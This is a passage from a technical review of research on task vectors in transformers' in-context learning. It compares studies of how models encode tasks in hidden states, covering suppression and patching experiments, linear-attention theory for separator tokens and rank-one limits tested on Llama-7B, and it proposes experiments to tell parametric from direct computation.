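| Markov chains | Task plane | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task plane | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Perpendicular | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random perpendicular directions did 2–3% damage. This pattern is a double dissociation, in which each intervention harms one ability and largely spares the other. It is strong evidence that the model handles major and new tasks by different routes in its middle layers. The two were less clearly separated in the first and last layers.

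The sizes need some care. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component they were suppressing. Subtracting it twice reverses it, which gives later layers a misleading signal about the task instead of none, and this probably explains how the damage can exceed 100%. (For new regression tasks, a figure caption in their appendix gives 130–175% in the same layers, which supports the same conclusion.)

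The task plane also contains some information about new tasks. In the early layers of the Markov model, a linear decoder could read the symbol-pair statistics of an unseen chain from directions that included almost the whole plane. The plane seems to encode which known chains the new one resembles. Yet suppressing the plane in the middle layers hardly affected the model's predictions for new chains, so information about a task can be decodable from a part of the hidden state that its predictions barely depend on.

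For dice, the perpendicular directions came to hold the running frequencies of the faces, and for Markov chains, they came to hold the frequencies of symbols following the current one. For regression, they mostly held a single number, the prediction $x_t \cdot \hat w$ for the current input, and almost nothing about $\hat w$ itself. The search allowed only two directions and covered only input positions, so $\hat w$ may well exist elsewhere in the model.

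### Brackets that don't reduce to a summary

In all three kinds of data, the next token depends on the task and at most the current token. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on data with a longer structure. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, of which there are 16,796. They scatter the brackets in order among random digits, so a sequence for the short string (()) might begin

> 3 ( 0 5 ( 2 ) 1 1 )

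The hidden states contained much more than the number of brackets still open, which would be a natural summary of the context. Depending on the layer, this count left 58–84% of their variance unexplained, whereas the full list of brackets so far left only about 3%. After seven brackets there are 35 possible lists, and a classifier using a two-dimensional projection of the last layer identified the right one 98.6% of the time.

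This model forms no compact task summary, and a single average per string would be a poor task vector because the correct prediction depends on the position in the string. The states after three brackets and after fifteen require different predictions, even in the same string.

It is less clear that the model had a compact alternative. If it was trained on all 16,796 strings equally often, the open count and the number of brackets so far would be enough to predict the next bracket. If it was trained on a small sample, it would need the full list of brackets so far to determine which strings were still possible, and keeping that list would be the right way to identify the task. The paper does not establish which case applies.

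Long memory alone does not cause the failure. Yan and colleagues also trained models on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous ones, and the states still settled once the analysis accounted for all of those symbols. For the chains that depend on ten symbols, this reduced the unexplained variance from 90% to 8%.

### The conflict with deeper regression models

Yan and colleagues found a clear task encoding in the middle layers of their 16-layer regression model, but Yang and colleagues found no distinct single-layer task vector in regression models with four or more layers. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this contrast.

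| | Yan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Three, or three major tasks plus up to 1,024 minor ones | A continuum |
| Task vector | Average over many sequences and late positions | Hidden state at one position, probably averaged over 50 prompts |
| Position | Inputs | Last output |
| Intervention | Change the component in the task plane and keep the context | Replace a whole state in a prompt with no demonstrations |

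The number of tasks may matter most. Two rough numbers in a hidden state are enough to tell three tasks apart, whereas a continuum of tasks requires six accurate weights. The intervention in Yan and colleagues' study is also much milder, because the steered model keeps its context and most of its original hidden state. Steering can therefore succeed even if the task vector would be useless in an empty prompt.

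Depth alone does not prevent a transformer from clearly encoding a few tasks. But this doesn't show that Yang and colleagues' deeper models contained a task vector that their test missed. The closest match to a continuum of tasks in Yan and colleagues' work is new tasks, and on these the important directions held the prediction for the current input. Pasting that prediction into a prompt with a different query would not help. The comparison is imperfect because Yang and colleagues took their states from outputs in the prompt, before the query appeared.

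Neither group applied the other's test. To resolve the conflict, one could train three versions of the same deep regression model, one on three tasks, one on a few hundred and one on an unlimited supply, and run both tests on each. If pasting failed even with three tasks, the conflicting results would mainly be due to the different tests. If pasting worked with three tasks but worked less well as the number grew, the training tasks would be the more likely cause.

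## Separator tokens and the limits of a single vector

Hendel and colleagues found task vectors at the arrows in language-model prompts, but Yang and colleagues found nothing transferable at the separators in their small transformers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Yuxin Dong and three colleagues, analyses mathematically what a transformer can store at a separator and what it gains by doing so. They conjecture that a pasted task vector works like a single demonstration. In the first version, from June 2025, this demonstration is a linear combination of the ones in the prompt. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, they make the looser claim that it is a "representative" demonstration distilled from the originals.

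### A simplified transformer

The analysis uses linear attention, which applies similarity scores directly instead of first converting them into positive weights that sum to one, as ordinary attention does. The model also has no feed-forward blocks, which makes its training loss simple enough to study exactly.

The task is $y = Wx$, where $x$ and $y$ each have $d$ entries and $W$ is a random $d \times d$ matrix. Each token has one half for an input and one half for an output. Dong and colleagues compare three ways to write the prompt:

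| Prompt form | Tokens for a demonstration | Tokens for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Single | (x, y) | (x_test, 0) |
| Pair | (x, 0), (0, y) | (x_test, 0), (0, 0) |
| Triplet | (x, 0), (0, 0), (0, y) | (x_test, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |

The empty token in the middle of a triplet serves as the arrow. The model writes its prediction into the output half of the last token.

In the pair and triplet forms, each layer adds the following to token $z_i$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $x_i$ is the token's input half:

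$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big(x_j^\top C\, x_i + D_{ji}\big)\, V z_j$$

Training sets $C$, $D$ and $V$. The term with $C$ compares the contents of two tokens, while $D$ depends only on their positions.

The set-up assumes that content comparisons use only the input halves and that $V$ keeps the two halves separate. It also lets tokens attend to later tokens, which GPT-2 doesn't allow. Dong and colleagues also study critical points, which are weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training can settle only at such a point, but they do not prove that it reaches any of the ones they describe.

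### Joining pairs and taking gradient steps

With single-token demonstrations, one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the demonstrations. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices whose columns are the inputs and outputs in the prompt. Starting from an estimate of zero, a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\hat W = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i^\top = \eta\, Y X^\top$$

The prediction is then $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$. Linear attention computes this directly by scoring each input against the query and summing the outputs weighted by those scores. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines rely on the same sum early in training. Additional attention layers take more gradient descent steps and also transform the inputs so that the descent converges faster.

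In the pair form, $x_i$ and $y_i$ start in different tokens. The first layer uses the position term $D$ to join them, and the remaining layers take the gradient steps. Dong and colleagues trained models with four-entry inputs and found that a pair model does better than a single-token model with one fewer layer, but worse than one with the same number of layers. They attribute its advantage over the shallower model to the first layer, which begins transforming the inputs while it joins the pairs.

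In the triplet form, the first layer can also write a weighted sum of the demonstrations into each separator. Separator $i$ then holds

$$\big(\alpha_1 X\beta_i,\ \alpha_2 Y\beta_i\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ lists one weight per demonstration and the $\alpha$s are constants. This is the task vector in their theory. For a linear task it is also a correct demonstration, apart from scale: if $W$ sends $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, it must send $x_1 + x_2$ to $y_1 + y_2$. Later layers can use it in their gradient steps like any other demonstration.

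Dong and colleagues conclude that task vectors emerge naturally in this model, but their theorem shows only that a certain family of weight settings, which allows task vectors, contains critical points. In the June 2025 version, the proof uses only members of the family whose separators receive nothing from the demonstrations, so the theorem would hold even if trained models never formed a task vector. Their experiments are better evidence, because plots of $D$ from trained triplet models do show the weights for these sums.

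### Why filling the separators doesn't reduce the loss

Whether or not a model fills its separators, it can reach the same in-context loss. Dong and colleagues' analysis of a two-layer model makes this easy to see. Assume the first layer moves information only by position, and let $\Lambda$ be the matrix whose columns are the $\beta_i$. The model's estimate of $W$ is then

$$\hat W = a\,YX^\top + b\,Y\Lambda\Lambda^\top X^\top$$

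The ordinary demonstrations contribute the first term and the separators contribute the second. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the learned weights. Dong and colleagues prove that $\Lambda\Lambda^\top = \lambda I$ wherever the loss is lowest, where $\lambda$ is some number and $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives

$$\hat W = (a + b\lambda)\,YX^\top$$

So the separators only rescale an estimate the model already has. A model with empty separators, $\lambda = 0$, can make exactly the same predictions by adjusting $a$. The training results are consistent with this, since pair and triplet prompts led to almost the same loss in both the two-layer and three-layer models.

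This matters for the weak encodings in small transformers. If a task vector at the separators doesn't improve predictions, ordinary training doesn't push the model to form one there, even when the architecture makes it easy.

Separators become useful once training includes dropout of whole tokens, which sets randomly chosen tokens to zero in each layer. Suppose the token that holds the third demonstration is set to zero after the first layer. Without separators, the next gradient step can't use that demonstration, but some of its information survives if separators hold weighted sums that include it. Dong and colleagues show that the best weights are more even under dropout, because the loss then penalises relying heavily on a few tokens.

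Dong and colleagues also worked out the best weights for causal attention, which decline from the latest demonstration to the earliest. To check this in a language model, they altered one demonstration at a time and measured how much the extracted task vector changed. The changes followed a similar trend. However, developers don't always use dropout when they train language models. Dong and colleagues suggest that normalization and position encodings disturb the tokens in a way comparable to dropout, but they do not test this.

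### Does this explain the empty separators in small transformers?

A lack of dropout may explain part of the result. Yang and colleagues don't mention dropout in describing their training set-up, and Dong and colleagues' account implies that a model trained without it could perform just as well without storing task information in its separator tokens.

However, a model may still store information in its separators even when doing so has no benefit. Dong and colleagues' own triplet models stored information in theirs, and the description of that training doesn't mention dropout either. When two solutions have the same loss, the initial weights or the details of the optimiser may determine which one the model learns.

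The models also differ in two relevant ways. Yang and colleagues' model has to predict at the last separator, whereas Dong and colleagues add an empty token for the prediction, which leaves the separators free for other uses. Dong and colleagues prove that a model with twice the width and two attention heads can work without this token. The first layer of their model also needs explicit position information to join the pairs, while Yang and colleagues' model receives none.

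The biggest difficulty is that the theory doesn't explain the task vector that Yang and colleagues did find. That vector appeared in the format without separators, which is closest to Dong and colleagues' pair form, and the critical points for that form include no task vector. One could test the dropout explanation by training Yang and colleagues' separator models with and without token dropout and running task vector prompting on both.

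### One demonstration gives a rank-one map

If a pasted vector acts as one demonstration with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$, a single gradient step gives, up to scale,

$$\hat W = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of the same vector, $Y\beta$. The query affects only the size and sign of the output.

Such a map can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. If it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, both must be multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the map twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$.

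For example, let $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, and suppose the prompt demonstrates both $x \to y$ and $y \to x$. The result depends on how the model weights the two demonstrations:

| Weights β | Combined demonstration | Prediction for x, should be (0, 1) | Prediction for y, should be (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) → (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
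| (1, −1) | (1, −1) → (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

With the first set of weights, the vector handles only one direction of the swap. Equal weights make $x$ and $y$ indistinguishable. Opposite weights come closest, since each prediction points more towards the right answer than the wrong one.

Dong and colleagues tested the single-demonstration idea in their trained linear transformers by pasting the state from the last separator into a zero-shot prompt. The vector performed much like one real demonstration. But they used only tasks where $W$ has rank one, and they scored only the direction of the prediction, not its length. In such a task, all correct outputs lie along one line, so a single demonstration reveals almost everything the score measures. The experiment supports the idea that the vector acts like one demonstration, but it could not show whether the vector fails on tasks of higher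 rank.

### Swapping letters and words in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues looked for that failure in a language model. Yang et al. give some reason to expect a linear theory to carry over, since they found that a trained task vector's effect passes largely linearly through a language model's later layers. Dong and colleagues also traced which attention links mattered most for a prediction. At layer 10, each output drew mainly on its own input-output pair. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the outputs, and pasting a task vector worked best at layer 13. This resembles the joining and summing in the linear model.

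To build tasks that a rank-one map can't solve, they combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. In the case-swapping task, a prompt might include "a → A" and "B → b", and the model has to change the case of whatever letter comes next. With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B had the following accuracy:

| Task, in both directions | In context | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
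| English and French | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and gerund | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present and past perfect | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Case swapping gives the clearest result. The task vector scored 0.91 when the task was only to produce upper case and 0.99 for only lower case. On the combined task, it usually led to the right letter but not the right case, much like the equal weights in the small example. The results for French and the two past forms are harder to interpret, because the model got only about half the answers right even with the demonstrations in its prompt.

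Dong and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to the two special cases in the proof, treating copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$. This explanation works well for copying, but for antonyms it assumes the model represents "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors. A simpler explanation is that the antonym relation is the same in both directions, so the model never has to work out which of two tasks to perform.

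### A limit on the vector, or on how the model forms it?

If every output were a multiple of one vector, as the rank-one argument literally implies, a task vector couldn't convert lower case to upper case either, because that task has 26 different answers. Llama-7B does this with an accuracy of 0.91, so it must combine the task vector with something else, such as the query itself or knowledge stored in its weights.

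That addition can remove the obstacle to swapping. In the small example, suppose later layers add the query to the rank-one prediction. Opposite weights then solve the task exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dong and colleagues' linear model can't do this, because the output half of its last token starts empty and $V$ keeps the halves apart. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this restriction. If its hidden states represent case as a single direction, it could swap the case of any letter by reversing the component along that direction and leaving the rest unchanged.

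The difficulty would then be forming the vector. The model must give positive weights to demonstrations that go from lower to upper case and negative weights to the others. In the linear theory, the weights depend only on position, so the model can't weight demonstrations by their direction. The failure in Llama-7B may therefore reflect how that model builds its task vectors rather than a limit on what a single vector can do.

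Other results fit poorly with a strict reading of the conjecture. On grammatical tasks such as plurals and verb forms, Llama-13B reached 85% accuracy with a task vector, compared with 56% with one real demonstration and 84% with three. The difference between the task vector and one demonstration is large, although a well-chosen combination of ten demonstrations could be more useful than a typical single one. Dong and colleagues also tried pasting a separate task vector at every arrow in prompts that kept their demonstrations. On the two-way tasks with four demonstrations, this raised accuracy only from 70.4%, with one vector, to 72.5%. They think the gain was small because language models rely mostly on the last arrow. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also reports evidence that a single vector can be insufficient, and suggests that language models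 distribute their knowledge of a task.

### What changes when training shapes the vector

*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) compares extracted task vectors with vectors trained directly for each task. It keeps GPT-2 Large's weights frozen and tests each direction of a task separately. The table also includes a small added network that adjusts the query's hidden state using both the query and a summary of the demonstrations.

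| Accuracy in GPT-2 Large | Extracted vector | Trained vector | Query-dependent update | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 0.10 or less | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Past to present | 0.10 or less | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Antonyms | 0.10 or less | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When an extracted vector fails on a task, another single vector may evidently still work. On the two verb tasks, one trained vector worked far better than the extracted one, and on the past-to-present task it also beat ten demonstrations. The query-dependent update did even better on these tasks, but it changes with each query, so it is not a pure task vector.

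Jhingran attributes the low scores of extracted vectors to the rank limit. This seems doubtful, because an extracted vector scored 0.91 on the present-to-past task in Llama-7B. He also found that trained vectors do poorly on antonyms, whereas Dong and colleagues found antonyms to be an exceptional case in which task vectors work. Jhingran suggests that a fixed vector can trigger a grammatical rule the model has already learned, but cannot store a list of arbitrary word pairs.

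The rank limit excludes no tasks in Yang and colleagues' linear regression. The output is a single number, so each task is a matrix with one row, which has rank at most one. A single demonstration with input $w/\|w\|$ and output $\|w\|$ could even encode the whole task, because the product of the two is $w$.

But the model can build that demonstration only if the weights depend on the outputs, as they do when it sums the products $y_i x_i$. If the weights depend only on position, the combined demonstration measures $w$ along one direction and leaves the other five undetermined. Even an ideal predictor that also knew the task's cluster would then have an expected squared error of $5\sigma^2$, or about 0.31 for $\sigma = 1/4$. The pasted vector in Yang and colleagues' ordinary three-layer model had a lower error, about 0.25. Averaging over prompts can't explain the difference, because an average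 of such demonstrations is still one demonstration. This model's encoding therefore seems to contain more than the linear theory predicts for a task vector.

For tasks with several outputs, the limit depends on how later layers read the vector. A hidden state with 64 entries can store every entry of an 8 × 8 matrix, whatever its rank, but a model that treats the state as one demonstration can recover only a rank-one map from it. If training rewards the model for using a pasted vector, the layers that write it and those that read it can both adapt, and they might learn a format that avoids the limit. A regression task with several outputs would test this.

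## Why task information can be spread out or never stored

Yang and colleagues found that their deeper regression models predict well in context, but that no single hidden state restores the task when inserted into an empty prompt. They suggest that such models may encode the task "non-locally". This term can mean three different things, and each needs a different test.

### Three meanings of "non-local"

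Task information may be spread over several layers. Suppose the task is $w = (2, 3)$, and the query's position picks up the 2 in layer 3 and the 3 in layer 5, because the model needs four layers to work out the second weight. A state saved after layer 2 contains only the 2. A state saved after layer 4 may contain both, but pasting it there is too late for layer 3, which has already run on an empty prompt. No single layer passes the test, even though the model computes and uses both weights.

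The information may instead be spread across token positions, as in the earlier example of a weight vector split between two outputs. In that case, a state pasted from a single position lacks part of the task information, whichever layer it comes from.

Or the model may combine the demonstrations with the query from the start and never form a separate summary of the task. The state at the query's position might then hold only the product $w \cdot x$, which does not determine $w$. Yan and colleagues' regression model appeared to work this way on new tasks. The directions that mattered held the prediction for the current input and almost no information about $w$.

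This last case needs a more careful definition. In a GPT-2-style transformer, no position can draw on later ones, so every state before the query is independent of the query. Taken together, those states always contain the task, if only because they contain the demonstrations. What can be missing is a compact summary. With six inputs, 63 demonstrations amount to 441 numbers, while $w$ has six. (Yan and colleagues' bracket model also lacked a compact summary, though its task was of a different kind.)

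### Two routes to the same answer

A model can solve linear regression perfectly without a compact summary. Take two demonstrations and a query:

$$(1,0) \to 2, \qquad (1,1) \to 5, \qquad (2,1) \to\ ?$$

One route is to find the weights first. The first demonstration gives $w_1 = 2$ and the second gives $w_1 + w_2 = 5$, so $w = (2, 3)$. The answer is $2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 7$.

The other route starts from the query $(2,1)$, which is the sum of the two inputs, $(1,0) + (1,1)$. Because the function is linear, the answer must be the sum of the two outputs, $2 + 5 = 7$, which we can find without computing the weights.

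The same choice exists for any number of demonstrations. Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs, $y$ the list of outputs and $x_q$ the query. If the demonstrations determine the weights, the least-squares prediction is

$$x_q^\top \big[(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y\big] = \big[x_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top\big]\, y$$

The two sides differ only in the order of calculation. The left bracket is the estimated weight vector, which is computed from the outputs and doesn't depend on the query. The right bracket is a list of coefficients, one per demonstration, which depends on the query but not on the outputs. In the example, the coefficients are $(1, 1)$. For the query $(1, -1)$, they change to $(2, -1)$, giving $4 - 5 = -1$. The weights on the left side stay the same and give $2 - 3 = -1$.

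Both routes give the same prediction on every prompt, so they have the same in-context loss. Behavioural experiments can't distinguish them either. Raising the second output from 5 to 6, for example, raises the answer by 1 in both cases. One can even recover the weights from a model that never computes them, because its answers to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are 2 and 3 by either route. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers stray from ideal predictions when a short context leaves the task ambiguous, but comparing outputs in this way cannot reveal which route a model takes.

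Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, call the two routes parametric and non-parametric. They expect the direct, non-parametric route to come more naturally to transformers, because attention already compares a query with earlier inputs and averages information from them. This route is also the better choice for some data. For example, a function drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over random curves, can need infinitely many numbers to describe, so no hidden state could hold the whole task. They could not find a task latent to steer in their standard transformers, though demonstrations in these models can also attend to the query, unlike in GPT-2.

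### What decides between the routes

If two solutions have the same loss, the architecture and the course of training must determine which one the model learns. Gibson and colleagues' Markov models, for example, sometimes predict directly from the context with an induction head instead of using a task vector.

Gibson and colleagues also trained transformers whose second attention layer had to average evenly over the sequence, which makes an induction head impossible. With hidden states of about 100 dimensions, these models still learned to predict chains they had never seen. A summary can therefore replace the induction head, at least in a model wide enough to store all 100 entries of the table. The main experiments used a width of 64, so a full summary may not have fit.

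The induction head also gets a head start that has little to do with its final usefulness. Gibson and colleagues worked this out in a simplified transformer with attention only. Averaged over random chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier. This small regularity teaches the first layer to attend to the previous symbol, which is half of what an induction head needs. When the researchers removed the regularity by redrawing the second-to-last symbol, attention to the previous symbol grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, so it started more slowly. (The simplified model has no feed-forward blocks and so can't form their kind of task vector, which means this result explains how one route gets going but not why it beats the other.)

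### Do deeper and wider models take the direct route?

Yang and colleagues attribute the weak encodings in larger regression models to extra capacity, which they say lets a model approximate least squares in one pass without relying on a stored task. The first part of this explanation, that extra capacity lets a model approximate least squares, has good support. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers of different depths with standard algorithms on noiseless regression with eight inputs. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to ordinary least squares.

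But least squares describes the predictions, and a model can make them whether or not it computes $w$. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence from inside the network, and the existing evidence is, if anything, against it.

On a problem with four inputs, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small auxiliary networks that predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ starting around layer 7 and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. In the two-demonstration example, $X^\top y$ is $2\,(1,0) + 5\,(1,1) = (7, 5)$, and multiplying it by $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ gives the weights $(2, 3)$. The two quantities therefore became readable in the order the first route would calculate them, whereas the direct route doesn't need either one.

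This evidence is limited because the probe may have finished a calculation that the model had only begun. The probe could combine states from many positions, and a small nonlinear network decoded the weights better than a linear map did. The probe failed on the input layer, however, which shows that it could not do the regression from scratch. A second limit is that the researchers did not test whether changing the decoded weights changed the model's prediction to match.

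The probes also suggest where $w$ is stored. With few demonstrations, they relied mainly on the latest output. With more than four, they relied about equally on all the outputs after the fourth. Each of these outputs could hold a copy of $w$ or only a piece of it. Only the second possibility would prevent a single state from transferring.

Depth could also be expected to improve a stored $w$. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, trained simplified transformers to output the weight vector itself instead of the answer to a query. They proved that the best a single linear-attention layer can do is one step of gradient descent:

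$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n + d + 1} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $d$ the number of inputs. For their noiseless data, a calculation shows that this estimate leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the squared error from guessing. With six inputs, that is 54% after six demonstrations and 10% after 63, although six are enough to determine $w$ exactly. When the model could write successive estimates as extra tokens and improve on each one, it recovered the weights almost perfectly. More layers also allow more steps, so a deeper model should be better able to compute $w$, but it may not do so when the loss rewards only correct answers.

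The explanation is even weaker for width. Akyürek and colleagues found that, with eight inputs, hidden states of about 16 numbers were enough for predictions close to those of ridge regression. Yang and colleagues' narrower models had hidden states of 64 numbers for six inputs. If those models already have room to predict this well, widening the hidden states to 256 numbers probably isn't needed to make the direct route possible, though it might make that route easier to learn.

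The loss of transfer in larger models therefore fits the direct route, but it fits weights spread over several layers or positions equally well.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Patching could decide the matter. Take the earlier prompt and a second one that differs in its first output only:

$$\text{A: } (1,0) \to 2,\ (1,1) \to 5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1,0) \to 3,\ (1,1) \to 5$$

Prompt B has the weights $(3, 2)$, so the query $(2, 1)$ gives 8 instead of 7. We can run the model on prompt A and, after some middle layer, replace the state at one of the outputs with the matching state from prompt B.

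| State taken from B | Prediction by the direct route | Prediction if the last output holds w |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 8 | 7 |
| Second output | 7 | 8 |
| Both outputs | 8 | 8 |

On the direct route, the query still has to read each demonstration's own output, so the changed 3 matters and the second output, which is 5 in both prompts, does not. If the last output already holds a summary, the pattern reverses. The first output no longer matters, while the second carries B's weights even though its own demonstration is the same. Replacing both is a check on timing: if the prediction stays at 7, the query has already collected what it needs, and the patch came too late. (In a real model the inputs' positions can hold information about earlier demonstrations as well, so they would need the same treatment.)

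One would repeat this after every layer. In a model that forms a summary, early layers should match the middle column of the table and later layers the right-hand one. Under Yang and colleagues' hypothesis, this change occurs in three-layer models but never in deep ones. If the first output holds only the first weight and the second holds only the second, replacing either output alone mixes the two tasks. Replacing the first output gives the weights $(3, 3)$ and a prediction of 9, and replacing the second gives $(2, 2)$ and a prediction of 6. A model that takes gradient steps could also give predictions that match neither column, because each layer may update every output position with information from the others. Such a result would therefore need further tests.

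The method would work best with about as many demonstrations as inputs. With 63 demonstrations, changing one output hardly affects the answer by either route.

### Why a summary might take several layers

A model that does form a summary may have good reason to build it up gradually. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, analysed transformers in which each layer can collect only a few numbers from the demonstrations. Each layer averages those numbers over the context and adds them to a running summary:

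$$\varphi_{\ell+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\Phi_\ell$ is everything the first $\ell$ layers have collected. A feed-forward block controls the function $\lambda$, which determines what the next layer collects and can depend on the summary so far. The query has access only to the summary, not to the demonstrations, which rules out the direct route. This design therefore can't show which route an ordinary transformer takes, but it does show when a summary benefits from depth.

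To compare deep and shallow models fairly, Raj and Reddy had both collect $M$ numbers. The deep model has $M$ layers and collects one number in each, while the shallow model collects all $M$ in a single layer. In linear regression, each number is a noisy measurement of the task's weight vector along one direction.

If the weights come from a normal distribution, depth gives no advantage, because the result of one measurement doesn't change which other directions are best to measure. A single layer can therefore take the best measurements all at once.

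Depth helps when what a model should measure next depends on what it has already measured. Suppose there are three weights, called root, left and right. When root is positive, left is zero and right is nonzero, and when root is negative, the reverse is true. A two-layer model can measure root first and then only the nonzero weight of the other two. A one-layer model's measurements can't depend on the value of root. It can measure the sum of left and right, since one of them is always zero, but the sum includes the noise from both.

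This handicap grows with the size of the tree, because each level has twice as many weights as the one above. Raj and Reddy used eight levels, or 255 weights, only eight of which are nonzero in any task. They estimate that noise hides the correct branch after about three levels when a model measures such sums, and after five to six levels when it follows the branches one at a time.

The researchers trained eight copies of each design. With normally distributed weights, the deep and shallow models had about the same error. With the tree, the deep model beat the best one-layer strategy they could find but did not match the branch-by-branch strategy. Longer contexts and larger feed-forward blocks didn't close the gap. Depth gave standard transformers a similar advantage.

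Raj and Reddy then tested whether early results guide later layers. They ran the model on one task but, from a chosen layer onwards, made it take the measurements it had selected for another task. The error rose most when the two tasks' branches separated near the root and the replacement began early. It barely changed when the tasks were neighbours in the tree or the replacement began late. The later layers therefore depend on a partial task encoding to select their measurements, so a state from the middle of this process is useful to the model even though it is not a complete task vector.

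This probably does not explain Yang and colleagues' deeper models. Six weights fit easily into 64 numbers, so those models did not need to limit their measurements. Han and colleagues' sparse regression has a more suitable structure, because the active group determines which four weights need to be estimated. Their 12-layer model separated the groups at layer 5, leaving seven layers for the remaining computation. But it also had room for all 16 weights, and nobody has tested whether it selects its measurements in this way.

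### Decodable at most tokens, transferable at few

The clearest evidence about token positions comes from language models. Li and colleagues could decode the task at almost every formatting token but could reliably restore it only from the colon before the answer. They ran their main tests on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern in three Qwen3 models. For the decoders, they collected 100 states per task at each token and layer and held back a quarter for testing.

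As the number of examples rose to 32, the vectors at the colon also restored more of the task, roughly in step with the models' ordinary accuracy. This held for all 14 simple tasks except the two counting tasks. Between one answer and the next, the transferable form disappeared again, even though the decoders could still identify the task. Li and colleagues call these representations "just-in-time" because they appear at the point where the model has to answer.

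When an answer has several parts, such a vector can cover only some of the task. When a prompt asked for different operations on several words, such as an antonym followed by something else, the vector from the colon restored only the first operation. Information about the later ones formed at the commas between the answers. Patching the commas alone didn't fully restore the later operations, so Li and colleagues suspect that the colon and the commas each hold part of the task. When one operation applied to a whole list, a single vector could sometimes support the entire answer.

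The two kinds of representation also overlap. Li and colleagues trained decoders on tokens that did not transfer, and those decoders also worked on the colon. The tokens that did not transfer may therefore hold a weaker or incomplete version of the same information.

These results suggest that the tests on small models could miss some task encodings. In Yang and colleagues' main format, the query directly follows the last output, and the model makes its prediction at the query's position. If the model encoded the task only when answering, it would do so at an input, and a test that saves states at outputs would miss it. In the language models' prompts, the colon comes after the query, but replacing the real query with a dummy one still gave a usable vector. A task encoding can therefore form late and remain largely independent of the query. Li and colleagues caution that some of their findings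 may apply only to models trained on natural language.

### What follows from a failed transfer

When task vector prompting fails on a model that predicts well in context, the failure shows only that none of the tested states was enough, by itself, for the later layers to perform the task in an otherwise empty prompt. It doesn't show whether the model still encodes the task or computes the answer directly from the demonstrations. A further test could distinguish these explanations because each predicts a different result.

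| Possible reason for the failure | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Task spread over layers | Paste states at several layers at once | The task returns |
| Task spread over positions | Replace the states at all outputs, keeping the full prompt | The new task takes over, though no single state is enough |
| Task forms only at the query's position | Save states there with dummy queries and isolate what they share | Adding the shared part changes the task for any query |
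| Later layers can't read the state in a short prompt | Change the encoding within a full prompt | The prediction follows the change |
| No compact summary | Patch individual outputs, as with prompts A and B | Each output keeps its own separate influence until the query reads it |

The second test replaces every output, including the demonstrations' own. This would make a model using the direct route switch tasks too, so without the patches to individual outputs, the result does little to show which route a model uses.

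Direct computation is the hardest of these explanations to establish, because it requires showing that no summary exists, and any search could have missed one. The case for it would be strong if single outputs kept their separate influence at every layer and the other four tests failed. Nobody has reported such a set of tests for Yang and colleagues' deep regression models.

A control model with the same depth and prompt format but different training would also help. If it passed task vector prompting, neither the depth nor the format could be why the first model fails.

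## The task vector prompting loss: training the encoding into a chosen layer

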